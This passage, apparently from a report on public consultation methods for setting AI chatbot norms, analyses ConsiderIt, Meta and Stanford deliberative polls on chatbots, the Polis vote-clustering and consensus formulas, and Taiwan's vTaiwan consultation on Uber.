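A later experiment, *Facilitating personal deliberation online* (2015), tested two versions of ConsiderIt on 36 people, using the question of Greece's position in the European Union. In one version the statements were already sorted into pros and cons, and in the other the users sorted them. With both versions, people's positions shifted and they felt they understood the issue better, but they did not become more open-minded in general. Because everyone used ConsiderIt, the study cannot show how it compares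 with open comment. Letting users sort the statements could suit questions about AI norms, where the same fact may count as a benefit to one person and a harm to another. For example, people could reasonably list "The chatbot remembers everything you tell it" as either a pro or a con.

The Living Voters Guide had no panel to check facts, so users had to judge them alone. At least half the points on the guide seemed to contain a verifiable claim, and the biggest difficulty users reported was deciding which claims to trust. The organizers later had library staff review selected points, according to the University of Washington's *Living Voters Guide adds fact-checking by Seattle librarians for 2012 election* (2012).

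Some tools that label arguments as for or against let users reply to them, and others don't. Your Priorities, the software behind the Better Reykjavik website, puts points for and against an idea in separate columns. Users vote points up or down instead of replying, so anyone who wants to answer a point has to add one to the other column. Decidim, which the city of Barcelona developed, lets people mark a comment as for, against or neutral toward a proposal, but keeps threaded replies so that others can argue with the commenter. Both cities use these tools to gather and rank proposals. Counts of ideas, comments and votes can indicate how busy such a site is, but not whether the same people would have backed different proposals in another format.

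### Two sides or several approaches

All of these formats ask people to be for or against something. Public Agenda, a US organization that works on public engagement, tested an alternative in eight focus groups on reforming Social Security, the US public pension program. Four groups received two debate-style arguments, and the other four received a short nonpartisan introduction and three approaches to the problem, each with its trade-offs. The moderators did not know what the researchers were studying.

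According to a summary of Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate*, people given the two arguments tended to make sweeping statements about personal responsibility or big government, vent about greed and corruption, and repeat themselves or wander off the subject. People given three approaches asked more about how Social Security works and where its problems come from. They were also more realistic about hard choices and came up with more ideas of their own.

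Eight groups are too few to show a change in endorsement, because one or two talkative people can sway a whole group's discussion. Public Agenda's report is about how people talked, and its researchers had expected the groups with three approaches to have better conversations. The materials also differed in several ways, so the trade-offs or the neutral introduction might have improved the discussion even with only two approaches.

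The study nevertheless points to a weakness of two-column summaries. Oregon's panels could not offer a third option because voters had to say yes or no to a measure that was already written. AI developers have more options. They could turn romantic roleplay off by default and let adults switch it on, or allow it with regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. If the summary covers only whether chatbots should play romantic partners, supporters of either arrangement have to choose a side, and the developer learns little about what they want. ConsiderIt's slider helps people express doubt, but it still runs from support to opposition.

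### False balance and self-selection

Critics of for-and-against summaries also worry about false balance, the impression that two sides have equal evidence or support because they have equal space. The Oregon experiments give some evidence that readers can resist this impression. Support in Jackson County rose from 63% to 75%, when it should have moved toward 50% if seeing both sets of arguments made every proposal look evenly matched. Readers of the Measure 73 statement also moved past an even split, from two-to-one support to three-to-two opposition.

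But those pages had findings above or beside the arguments, and nobody tested the arguments alone. One finding on Measure 73 was that mandatory minimum sentences had not proved a significant deterrent to sex crimes or drunk driving. If this had appeared only among the opponents' arguments, voters could have dismissed it as campaigning. An AI company with good evidence about emotional dependence could likewise present it as a finding and leave the columns for disagreements about what to do. Giving each side equal space would still not guarantee that their arguments are equally strong, so organizers have to test that separately.

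The order of arguments can also create an imbalance that the final vote doesn't show. In Jackson County, Gastil and colleagues gave some people the arguments in favor first, others the arguments against first, and the rest a mixture. The order made no significant difference to how people planned to vote, but it changed how they rated the arguments. When the case against came second, 63% rated it weak or very weak, but when it came first, 61% rated it strong or very strong. A developer that asked people which arguments they found convincing could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same text, even though order might have no effect on which norm people chose.

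Open comment has no fixed for and against columns, and anyone can propose an option the organizer overlooked. Its main drawback is self-selection, since it draws only people who hear about the consultation, care enough to respond and have time to write. When the Obama administration collected ideas from the public online, marijuana advocates and people who questioned Obama's citizenship at one point flooded the site. California's request for open comment on AI raises the same question about who responds.

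The Living Voters Guide illustrates how much self-selection can distort the result. Of 8,813 visitors, 468 registered and took a position on at least one measure, and only 147 wrote a point. On two of the most ideologically divided measures, voters statewide took the liberal side 36% of the time. Among users who skipped a follow-up survey, 60% of positions were liberal. Among those who answered it and whose positions the researchers could trace, all 20 positions were liberal. The group seems to have become less representative each time users were asked to do more, though the last figure rests on very few people. Freelon and colleagues also found that engagement with both sides fell as the required effort increased from reading points to adopting them to writing them.

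People who write more may gain influence even when everyone takes part. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and another AI drafted a budget for AI safety. Every agent sent one message per round, but the final budget came closer to an invented person's wishes when that person's agent was instructed to write longer messages. Real commenters differ in how much and how often they write, so an AI that condenses their comments could favor the longest ones unless its developer tests for this.

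The Living Voters Guide listed arguments for and against in two columns, but its participants were still unrepresentative of the public. The format of the arguments and the choice of participants are separate decisions, so a developer can use open comment for one task and a representative sample for another. It might first invite anyone to suggest rules for romantic chatbots and give reasons for them, counting each distinct idea once however many people submit it. A random sample could then compare the main options, with a case for and against each. Oregon's panels already divide the work similarly, with campaigners supplying most of the arguments and randomly chosen voters deciding which ones to include.

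## Deliberative polls on rules for chatbots

In a deliberative poll, participants answer questions after a weekend of reading and discussion, and the organizers treat their answers as the public's considered opinion. Unlike Oregon's panels, which spend a week writing one page for other voters, the participants write nothing for anyone else. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s, and the online publication Democracy Technologies reports that organizers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Meta began using it for AI in 2023. Its forums probably provide the most detailed evidence of how people's views on AI behavior norms change after they read arguments on both sides and discuss them.

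The organizers recruit people who resemble the population in characteristics such as age, gender and education, and survey them. They then send out briefing materials that explain the topic and give arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks these materials first. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Everyone hears the experts' answers and, often after a second round on another topic, takes the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without the briefing or discussions. Fishkin argues that the result shows what the whole public would think if everyone considered the issue under similarly good conditions.

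### The 2023 forum

Meta held its first forum on chatbots on October 28 and 29, 2023, with Fishkin's lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies research on behavior. Chang and colleagues report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals, and 1,108 others served as controls.

A reporter from Democracy Technologies watched some of the groups. Participants had received a 50-page information pack and attended two online sessions of about three hours each. They talked in video calls of roughly 8 to 12 people with no human moderator. Software queued the speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and nudged people who stayed quiet. In one group discussing romantic chatbots, the first speaker cited the film *Her* and had no objection to them as long as users were informed. The next found the idea creepy, then added that it might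 be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. Some people in the groups the reporter saw kept their cameras off and never spoke.

Each proposal came with pros and cons, but Chang and colleagues do not include them in their report on the results. Readers can see how far opinion on romantic chatbots moved, but cannot judge whether the arguments that may have moved it were equally strong on both sides. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab was more open about an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* offers the briefing materials alongside the final report.

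The table shows the percentage of participants who favored seven of the chatbot norms before and after the 2023 forum. An asterisk means that the change in participants' average answer differed significantly from the change in the control group's. People chose one of several answers about disclosure, so the asterisks in the first row refer to all of those answers together.

| Norm (shortened) | US | Germany | Spain | Brazil |
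|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users in every reply that they are talking to a bot | 34 → 19* | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6* | 28 → 27 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 47 → 52 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62* | 53 → 63 |
| Use the user's emotional cues to guide the conversation, if the user is informed | 55 → 61 | 67 → 76* | 58 → 69* | 64 → 68 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 37 → 37 | 26 → 37* | 30 → 37 | 38 → 38 |
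| Let entertaining characters say things some people find offensive | 45 → 53 | 38 → 45 | 43 → 49 | 52 → 46 |
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 44 → 34* | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38* | 42 → 30* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 67 → 78* | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88* | 77 → 83* |

At the start of the weekend, American participants slightly preferred a notice in every chatbot reply to any other form of disclosure. By the end, they preferred a single notice at registration (39%) or periodic reminders (37%), and only 3% thought no notice was necessary.

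Support depended more on the conditions in the proposals than on the discussion. After the forum, 19% of Americans supported making chatbots as humanlike as possible "even if the user is not informed," and 52% supported it if the user is informed. 43% would let chatbots personalize conversations using people's online activity, and 71% would do so with the user's permission. Support had changed by only 3 to 5 points over the weekend, rising for the two versions with a safeguard and falling for the two without one. People had good reason to answer these questions differently, since consent changes what is being proposed. But the organizers decided which proposals came with a safeguard, which gave them a lot of influence over which ones won a majority. A safeguard was not always enough, as only 37% of Americans supported the proposal on romance, which also required informed users.

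### Comparing participants with controls

To estimate the effect of the forum, Chang and colleagues subtract the change in the control group from the change among participants, a method called difference-in-differences. Consider Americans' views on using past conversations without informing the user, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Participants' average fell from 5.11 to 4.15, and the control group's fell from 5.14 to 4.77. The estimated effect is therefore

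(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.59.

The two groups started at almost the same level, which makes this one of the more trustworthy estimates from the forum. The fall among people who did not attend was more than a third as large as the fall among participants.

Subtracting the controls' change also reverses some of the apparent shifts in the table. Support among Americans for humanlike chatbots with informed users rose from 47% to 52%. Participants' average rating rose by 0.10 points, but the controls' rose by 0.40, so these figures are no evidence that the forum made Americans more supportive of humanlike chatbots.

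Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum changed some opinions. Its effects were most consistent on privacy. Only the table's two proposals about past conversations had significant effects in three countries. Effects on human-likeness and romance were scattered and mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

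Participants in different countries sometimes moved in opposite directions. Relative to the controls, Brazilians became less favorable to chatbots that draw on the perspectives of international organizations (by 0.55 points), while Spaniards became more favorable (by 0.49). This is some evidence that the briefing materials did not simply push everyone toward one answer. The materials could still have been slanted, since the same slant could have persuaded people in one country and annoyed people in another.

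A rise in support also does not always mean that opponents changed their minds. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 11.5 points, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share who answered "don't know" fell from 13% to 5%, and the share in the middle fell from 11% to 8%. Some individuals may have switched sides in both directions, but overall, support grew as the share of people who had not taken a side shrank. Deliberation seems to have helped people form an opinion more than it changed opponents' minds. If a company reported only the percentage in favor, it would look as though opponents had been persuaded.

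### Who took part

The gap between German participants and controls before the forum also complicates the result on romance. Participants' average rose from 3.77 to 4.31 while the controls' fell from 4.83 to 4.76, for an estimated effect of 0.60. If participants' first answers were unusually low partly by chance, their next answers would probably have risen even without deliberation, so some of the 0.60 may not be an effect of the forum.

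Before the forum began, German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, compared with about two expected by chance. In the United States, they differed only on the disclosure proposal. American participants initially wanted more frequent notices than the controls did, so part of their later move toward fewer notices may also be drift.

Differences like these probably arose from who turned up. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its online panels, and a third were interested in taking part. The organizers randomly assigned those who were interested to an invitation or to the control group, which should have made the two groups similar. However, only 39% of those invited attended, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey. The study therefore compares people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots with people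 willing to fill in another questionnaire. YouGov weighted both groups by age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for differences in patience or interest in AI.

The organizers could have reduced this problem by sending the second survey to everyone they had invited, instead of only to those who attended. Researchers could then have compared all the people invited with all the controls, which preserves the random assignment, and divided the difference by the attendance rate. If the invited group had moved by 0.2 points more than the controls, for example, the effect on those who attended would be about 0.2 ÷ 0.39, or 0.5 points. This assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who don't attend.

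Chang and colleagues write that the weighted results generalize to each country's population. That is a reasonable hope for the first survey. The second survey, taken after deliberation, describes opinions that most of the population doesn't hold, because most people haven't spent a weekend on the subject. It represents what they would think if they had only if the participants respond to arguments as other people would. The results from the four countries also can't be combined to represent users worldwide, because Meta selected the countries, all four have many Meta users, and the researchers treat the forum as four separate polls.

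### Later forums

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for people as well as answering questions. It had 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and Chang and colleagues report a control group of 1,033. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, describes participants' views on 19 proposals. They wanted to choose whether an agent remembers their behavior, instead of having memory on by default. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when they are picking up on emotional cues.

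The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, gives a different impression of the last finding. It reports that participants favored "human-like AI agents that can respond to emotional cues," and mentions their wish for transparency in a separate point. A product team that read only the first point could build such agents without the transparency that participants had set as a condition.

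Participants' views on loneliness also moved differently in the two forums. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose in all four countries, though barely in Brazil. In 2024, CDDRL reports, approval of a similar statement fell. The countries, the technology and the materials had all changed, so it is unclear which was responsible. The mixed results are still a reason to be cautious about claiming that deliberation makes people more favorable to AI companionship.

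In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum backed by Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarize the results without percentages. As in 2023, participants' views depended largely on whether a proposal came with a safeguard. They liked agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these when the user had to approve the final action. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses from location or language.

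Meta held a separate forum on AI glasses in the same month, which included a small test of framing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 Americans rated three proposals about what the glasses may record, first for the present and then for a future ten years away in which many people wear them. The future setting made little difference. After deliberation, 86% wanted to control all recording themselves in the present and 83% in the future, while 16% in both cases would let the glasses decide on their own. Support for a compromise, in which the glasses choose what to record but ask permission, was 46% for the present and 41% for the future, a difference the lab does not count as significant. However, the same people answered both sets of questions, and some may have wanted to be consistent. Randomly assigning each person to one setting would have been a stronger test.

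In all ten country samples that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists from 2023 to 2025, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives was higher after the event than before. The increases range from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. The lab does not compare these figures with those for the control groups, so some of the increase might have happened without the events. People may also have come to like AI by trying it, since the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points in each country in 2023. Or the materials for company-sponsored events may present AI favorably.

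*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports an experiment that had no company sponsor and produced a larger shift in the same direction. Researchers in Norway contacted a random sample of 24,001 people and recruited 207, of whom 118 deliberated and 89 served as controls. Participants rated their support, on a scale from 1 to 7, for three uses of AI by the government: deciding where to settle refugees, whom to parole from prison, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. Support for each use rose by 0.85 to 1.0 points more among those who deliberated than among the controls. This is about 14% to 17% of the scale, compared with 6% for the American result on past conversations.

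Parole remained the least popular use, so participants still distinguished between uses. But fewer than 1% of the people contacted took part, and 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample. The estimate reflects the combined effect of reading information, talking in groups and hearing experts.

### Reading and discussion

The Meta forums don't show whether the briefing or the discussion changed participants' opinions, because participants received both and controls received neither. If reading the briefing is enough, an AI company could send a for-and-against summary to thousands of people for less than the cost of a forum, but if discussion matters, a summary won't yield the same answers.

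In an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, published in 2010 as *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of discussing an issue from the effect of preparing for the event. Participants discussed the expansion of a local airport, which was already a prominent issue, and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, which was not. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, so partway through the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had prepared for the same event but not yet discussed that issue. Discussion changed opinions about the airport only slightly, but it changed opinions about revenue sharing much more. Many chatbot norms are probably more like revenue sharing, because few people have a settled view on whether a chatbot should remember last month's conversations.

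More recent evidence comes from Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, who reanalyzed the 2023 forum and two other deliberative polls. Average opinion can stay the same while many people trade places, so they measured how far participants' order changed, from the strongest opponent of a proposal to its strongest supporter. Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every possible pair of participants:

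τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

A τ of 1 means that every pair of people stayed in the same order, and a τ of 0 means that as many pairs reversed as stayed the same. On the typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.33 for participants, who deliberated, and 0.39 for controls, who only answered the questions twice. About 34 in every 100 pairs therefore reversed among participants, compared with 31 among controls. The difference appeared on 41 of 44 questions, but it was small. Most of the reordering would have happened without a forum, which suggests that many people hold these opinions loosely.

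Goyal and colleagues also found that participants' opinions usually became less spread out, with variance falling on 40 questions and rising on four. People who began with extreme views moderated them slightly more than the controls did. DeliberationBench reuses Meta's deliberative polls to judge whether chatbots influence people in a similar direction to deliberation.

The researchers examined group discussions from a 2021 poll at 38 American colleges and universities, in which 617 participants in 116 groups discussed proposals on politics, the economy and climate. A language model rated 6,232 statements by whether they supported the proposal, whether they included examples or anecdotes, and whether they introduced a new idea. Opinion moved toward the side the group had supported more in discussion. On a scale from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support), a group whose statements averaged 1.5 moved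 about 0.8 points out of 10 further toward the proposal than a group whose statements averaged 1 (neutral). People who had said nothing about the proposal also moved with their group, about three-quarters as much.

Examples and anecdotes strengthened this relationship, but new ideas had no detectable effect, possibly because the briefing materials had already supplied the main arguments and left the group to show what they meant in practice. A participant who describes a lonely relative, for instance, may make a familiar point about companionship persuasive. The measure counts any example, including an unrepresentative one, so the result does not necessarily show better reasoning.

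These are correlations, and Goyal and colleagues caution that the briefing could have changed people's opinions first, which then influenced what they said. Still, the results suggest that even an organizer who words the briefing carefully controls only part of the framing. Participants also frame the issue for each other, so two randomly formed groups with the same briefing can hear quite different arguments.

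### Who controls the materials

Critics of deliberative polls often object first to how the agenda is set. Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford lab chose the topics for the 2023 forum together, according to Democracy Technologies. Canning Malkin, who researches how citizens' assemblies choose their topics, told the publication that governments rarely approach such events neutrally, so "a ceiling has been set for the breadth and width of deliberation" before anyone selects the participants. The reporter adds that private companies pose a further problem because they are not accountable to the public as governments are.

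The 2023 agenda limited what participants could vote on. They could say whether a chatbot should use their past conversations, and on what conditions. One proposal would let a chatbot encourage people to reveal their "deepest thoughts and feelings" so that it could offer support, but none of the 38 proposals that Chang and colleagues describe addressed whether Meta should profit from such a chatbot. A group that thought of this objection could raise it in discussion or put it to the experts, but could not add a proposal and vote on it.

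The same criticism applies to the briefing. The Behavioural Insights Team created the educational materials for a forum that Meta sponsored. An advisory committee vetted them and also supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions. Experts who have approved a briefing may be less likely to notice what it leaves out. Before the 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants could also question a chatbot, and 57% did. The organizers had given it only the briefing materials, and it would not answer questions outside them, so participants could not use it to check whether the briefing had left something out.

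Fishkin defends deliberative polls on the grounds that participants do not have to accept the case they are given. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, he stresses that they "grappled with the pros and cons of each proposal" and questioned "panels of competing experts." Participants therefore discuss a one-sided claim with strangers and then hear specialists disagree about it, which is more scrutiny than most survey questions get. Fishkin's lab also argues that unchanged opinions are informative, because people have kept them after hearing the counterarguments. On this view, the steady majority against romantic chatbots is as informative as the growing opposition to secret use of past conversations.

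This answers the worry about slanted arguments well, and the opposite shifts in opinion in Brazil and Spain give it some support. It answers the worry about the agenda less well, because experts who debate a proposal do not replace it with a better one. But nobody has shown that a different briefing would have changed the results of a Meta forum, which is a gap in the critics' case.

The organizers could test fairly cheaply whether the framing of the briefing affects participants' conclusions. The 2023 forum had 166 groups, and software already assigns participants to groups at random. Half the groups could receive the usual briefing and the other half a version written by outside critics of the company, with the same proposals and experts for both. If both halves reached similar conclusions about romantic chatbots, Meta would have a strong reply to the charge that it had steered the result.

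## Polis and vTaiwan

Organizers who worry about a slanted briefing can use Polis, where participants vote on short statements without first reading a prepared case for or against anything. Other participants usually write most of the statements. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands have used Polis, and Anthropic used it to draft a constitution for a language model. The organizer can still frame the issue by choosing the question, writing the first statements and deciding which later ones to allow.

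### How Polis turns votes into groups

Polis participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the software, says in its guide *Polis* that the aim is to learn what large groups think "in their own words." Gelauff (2026) analyzed 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. The typical conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements and ran for 11 days. A typical participant cast about 30 votes in four minutes.

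The software stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Each cell contains 1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass, and many stay empty because few people vote on every statement. With 128 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Principal component analysis reduces these to two by finding the directions in which people's votes differ most. If people who favor romantic chatbots also tend to oppose age checks and reminders, for example, a single direction may capture all three disagreements.

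The software then looks for opinion groups on this two-dimensional map using k-means clustering. This method assigns each participant to the nearest of several centers, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis reports between two and five groups. It groups participants using only their votes, not the text of the statements.

Polis also ranks statements by how well they do across the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula, which multiplies one fraction for each group:

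score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted and keep the first few votes from counting too much.

Suppose 100 people vote on romantic chatbots and Polis finds a group of 80 and a group of 20. The statement "Adults should be free to have a romantic chatbot" wins over 76 people in the large group and 4 in the small one. Its score is

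(77 ÷ 82) × (5 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.21.

The statement "Romantic chatbots should remind users that they are machines" wins over 56 and 14:

(57 ÷ 82) × (15 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.47.

The statement about reminders scores more than twice as high as the one about freedom, although 70 people agree with the first and 80 with the second. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score this way so that a large group could not simply outvote a small one. As a result, a small group can also keep a popular norm off the list of consensus statements if it is united.

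The ranking depends on how the software groups people. If it had divided the same 100 people into two equal groups, with each statement's supporters split evenly between them, the statement about freedom would have scored 0.62 and the one about reminders 0.48. Adding groups also lowers scores, because the formula multiplies more fractions. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two large groups and 0.17 with five.

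Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping, so the final groups depend partly on the history of the conversation. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither grouping is necessarily better, but if a developer announces that "the public has two camps on romantic chatbots", the number of camps may be a result of how the software grouped the votes.

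The organizers of vTaiwan, the Taiwanese consultation process that made Polis famous, have described a simpler test. According to a transcript on archive.tw, a statement needs as many supporters as there are people in the larger group plus half of the smaller one. With groups of 80 and 20, that means 90 supporters. At most 10 people can then have withheld their support, so at least half of the smaller group must support the statement. Both statements about romantic chatbots would fail this test.

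### Where framing remains

Organizers in Gelauff's sample wrote a median of 23 seed statements before anyone else voted. Of these seeds, 70% received majority agreement, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote. Organizers may deliberately enter contentious claims, or participants may imitate whatever seems popular. Either way, a seed can frame an issue even if most participants reject it. If every seed about romantic chatbots concerns dependence, people who disagree with all of them have still spent their four minutes thinking about dependence.

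The wording also matters because people vote on a whole sentence, including its assumptions. Someone might want companies to stop exploiting loneliness but also want adults to be free to choose romantic chatbots, and would then have no good way to vote on "Companies should not exploit lonely people by offering romantic chatbots." About 82% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Participants may mostly write statements that others agree with, or they may tend to agree with whatever they see. An organizer could help distinguish these explanations by entering some statements along with their opposites.

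Moderators decide which submitted statements stay in a conversation. In about half of the conversations, new statements stayed hidden until a moderator approved them. In the rest, they appeared immediately, but a moderator could remove them. Moderators rejected about 45% of submitted statements overall, though a few large conversations raise this figure. The typical share was 14% or 30%, depending on the kind of conversation. Participants receive no notice when a moderator rejects their statement, so they cannot object.

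The order of statements is partly random, but Polis gives some of them a much better chance of appearing. Since January 2018 the intended rule has favored new statements, statements that divide the groups and statements that people agree with. It penalizes those that people pass on. Agreement enters the formula as the square of (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2). After ten votes, a statement that everyone liked therefore has

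(11 ÷ 12)² ÷ (1 ÷ 12)² = 121

times the weight of an otherwise similar statement that everyone disliked. In conversations with many statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available, so this weighting can determine which considerations most people ever see. An argument that the first ten voters happen to dislike may reach few of the people who would have found it persuasive.

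Polis also leaves out the reasons for and against each statement. Two people may agree that romantic chatbots should be for adults only, one because children need protection and the other because adults should be able to have them. Their votes look identical, and neither has had to consider the other's reason. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* also acknowledges that participants can view full or partial results while still taking part. This complicates any claim that Polis measures what people already thought.

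### The Uber case

vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement, a wave of mass protests in 2014 over how Taiwan's government made decisions. That December the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon held by g0v, a community of volunteer programmers. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, Tsai asked for volunteers to build a platform on which the entire nation could discuss policy. The process they created has four stages, which vTaiwan lists as proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Its best-known case, in the summer of 2015, was about UberX, a service in which drivers carried paying passengers in their own cars.

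Participants first read a prompt, whose original Chinese text is in *UberX 自用車載客*. It described online ride-hailing as an innovation that had spread quickly and asked whether UberX, with its "different choices and experiences," had to obey the same laws as taxis and rental cars. The prompt mentioned what passengers might like about UberX but none of the taxi drivers' complaints. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, add that it invited a yes-or-no answer, which may have made two opposing camps more likely. They suggest asking instead how Uber should be regulated, if at all.

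The instructions told people to begin each statement with "I feel," to put each feeling in its own statement and not to ask questions. They also explained that the system was meant to find diverse groups and the opinions they shared, rather than to count how many people held each view.

A moderator entered the first ten statements. Three were about identity, such as "I am a Taxi driver," and seven were about specific policies, including insurance for drivers and local taxes for Uber. These statements were more nuanced than the prompt and gave participants more to consider than whether to allow the service.

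Voting officially opened on July 15. Polis sorted voters into four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third, and there were still two when the vote ended in mid-August. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Other accounts put participation at 3,000 or more than 4,000, perhaps because they include people who looked at the page without voting.

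The moderator's edits affected at least one prominent result. On the second day, several participants wrote that the transport ministry had already ordered Uber to suspend its business but was failing to enforce the order. The moderator deleted some of these statements, possibly because they were too long. A shorter statement, which Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote as a replacement, called on the government to suspend Uber and added that "Citizens do not have to express their opinions on this matter." It received more negative votes than any other statement. Some voters may have opposed a ban, while others may have disliked being told that their opinions weren't needed. Someone who wanted the government to enforce the law but also valued the consultation could not express both views with one vote.

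The most widely shared view concerned taxi companies rather than whether to ban or allow Uber. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reports that 95% of participants across the groups agreed that the government should use the occasion to make taxi companies improve their management and quality control, so that drivers and passengers would enjoy service as good as Uber's. Moats and Tseng found that many people in both groups also wanted Uber to insure its drivers and passengers and follow local regulations.

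These results set part of the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on August 27, which included Uber representatives. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that 1,875 people "attended," a figure from Audrey Tang, a programmer in the g0v community who later became Taiwan's digital minister.

Uber also published its own reading of the votes, noting that 81% of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about safety, compared with 34% of people who had not. In its reply to vTaiwan, Uber attributed part of this gap to misunderstanding and promised to explain its safety features better. But people may avoid a service because they distrust it, so we can't tell from the votes whether using Uber made people trust it. A taxi association could have cited the same 34% as a reason for stricter rules.

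Moats and Tseng also dispute the usual description of the two groups as "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber." Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and might have accepted the company if it adapted to the law. The two groups formed slightly before a run of statements that simply praised or criticized Uber, so showing people two camps may have encouraged them to write for one side. Moats and Tseng cannot establish this, and their own maps leave out negative votes, an omission that would make participants look less divided than they were.

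### The rules that followed

Moats and Tseng write that the consensus entered the legislative process and led the transport ministry to revise several clauses. Uber later restarted in Taiwan by working with rental-car companies, under an agreement with the ministry. Nearly two years later, according to Uber's *Government Must Bear Responsibility for Changing Rules*, the ministry proposed changes to the rental-car regulations that would threaten the livelihoods of 10,000 drivers. In a second statement, *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry's 60-day consultation had excluded drivers, rental companies, passengers and platforms. Uber had an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it contrasts with 2015, when the company took part in a public meeting on rules for its own service.

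By March 2020, Taiwan had specific rules to keep Uber from competing directly with taxis, according to *Regulation of ride hailing apps in selected places* (2020), by the research office of Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat. The statement with 95% support had been that taxi companies should match Uber's quality, which does not settle how much competition they should face. Near-unanimous agreement on a statement can leave the main dispute unresolved. A developer might likewise find that almost everyone wants romantic chatbots to be "safe and honest" and still not know whether to offer them.

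### vTaiwan after Uber

vTaiwan reports that 80% of the 26 cases it had handled by the end of February 2018 led to decisive government action. It does not say what counts as decisive, and a government may act on an issue for reasons unrelated to the consultation. Insiders have also written some of the main research on vTaiwan. Tang, for example, co-wrote a widely cited study, *vTaiwan*, with Hsiao, Lin and colleagues.

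*Trailblazers of digital participation*, an assessment by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, attributes vTaiwan's limits to its weak position in government. Officials can refuse to discuss an issue through vTaiwan. The process also has several stages, which take a lot of time and favor educated people who are comfortable with technology, so Taiwan now uses it mainly for digital policy.

The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* gives a more favorable account, in which staff from agencies that can change a policy must take part. Both accounts could be true if officials must attend a consultation once it begins but can choose not to begin one. In that case, a government could frame the debate by choosing the topics, as Meta can with its forums.

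### Assemblies on AI and online information

Taiwan has since applied similar methods to AI. TIME's article *Audrey Tang* reports that in 2023 Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organization, introduced Alignment Assemblies, online forums where ordinary citizens discuss the uses, ethics and regulation of AI. In a conversation published by the digital ministry, moda, Tang also describes two face-to-face workshops on generative AI, in Taipei and Tainan.

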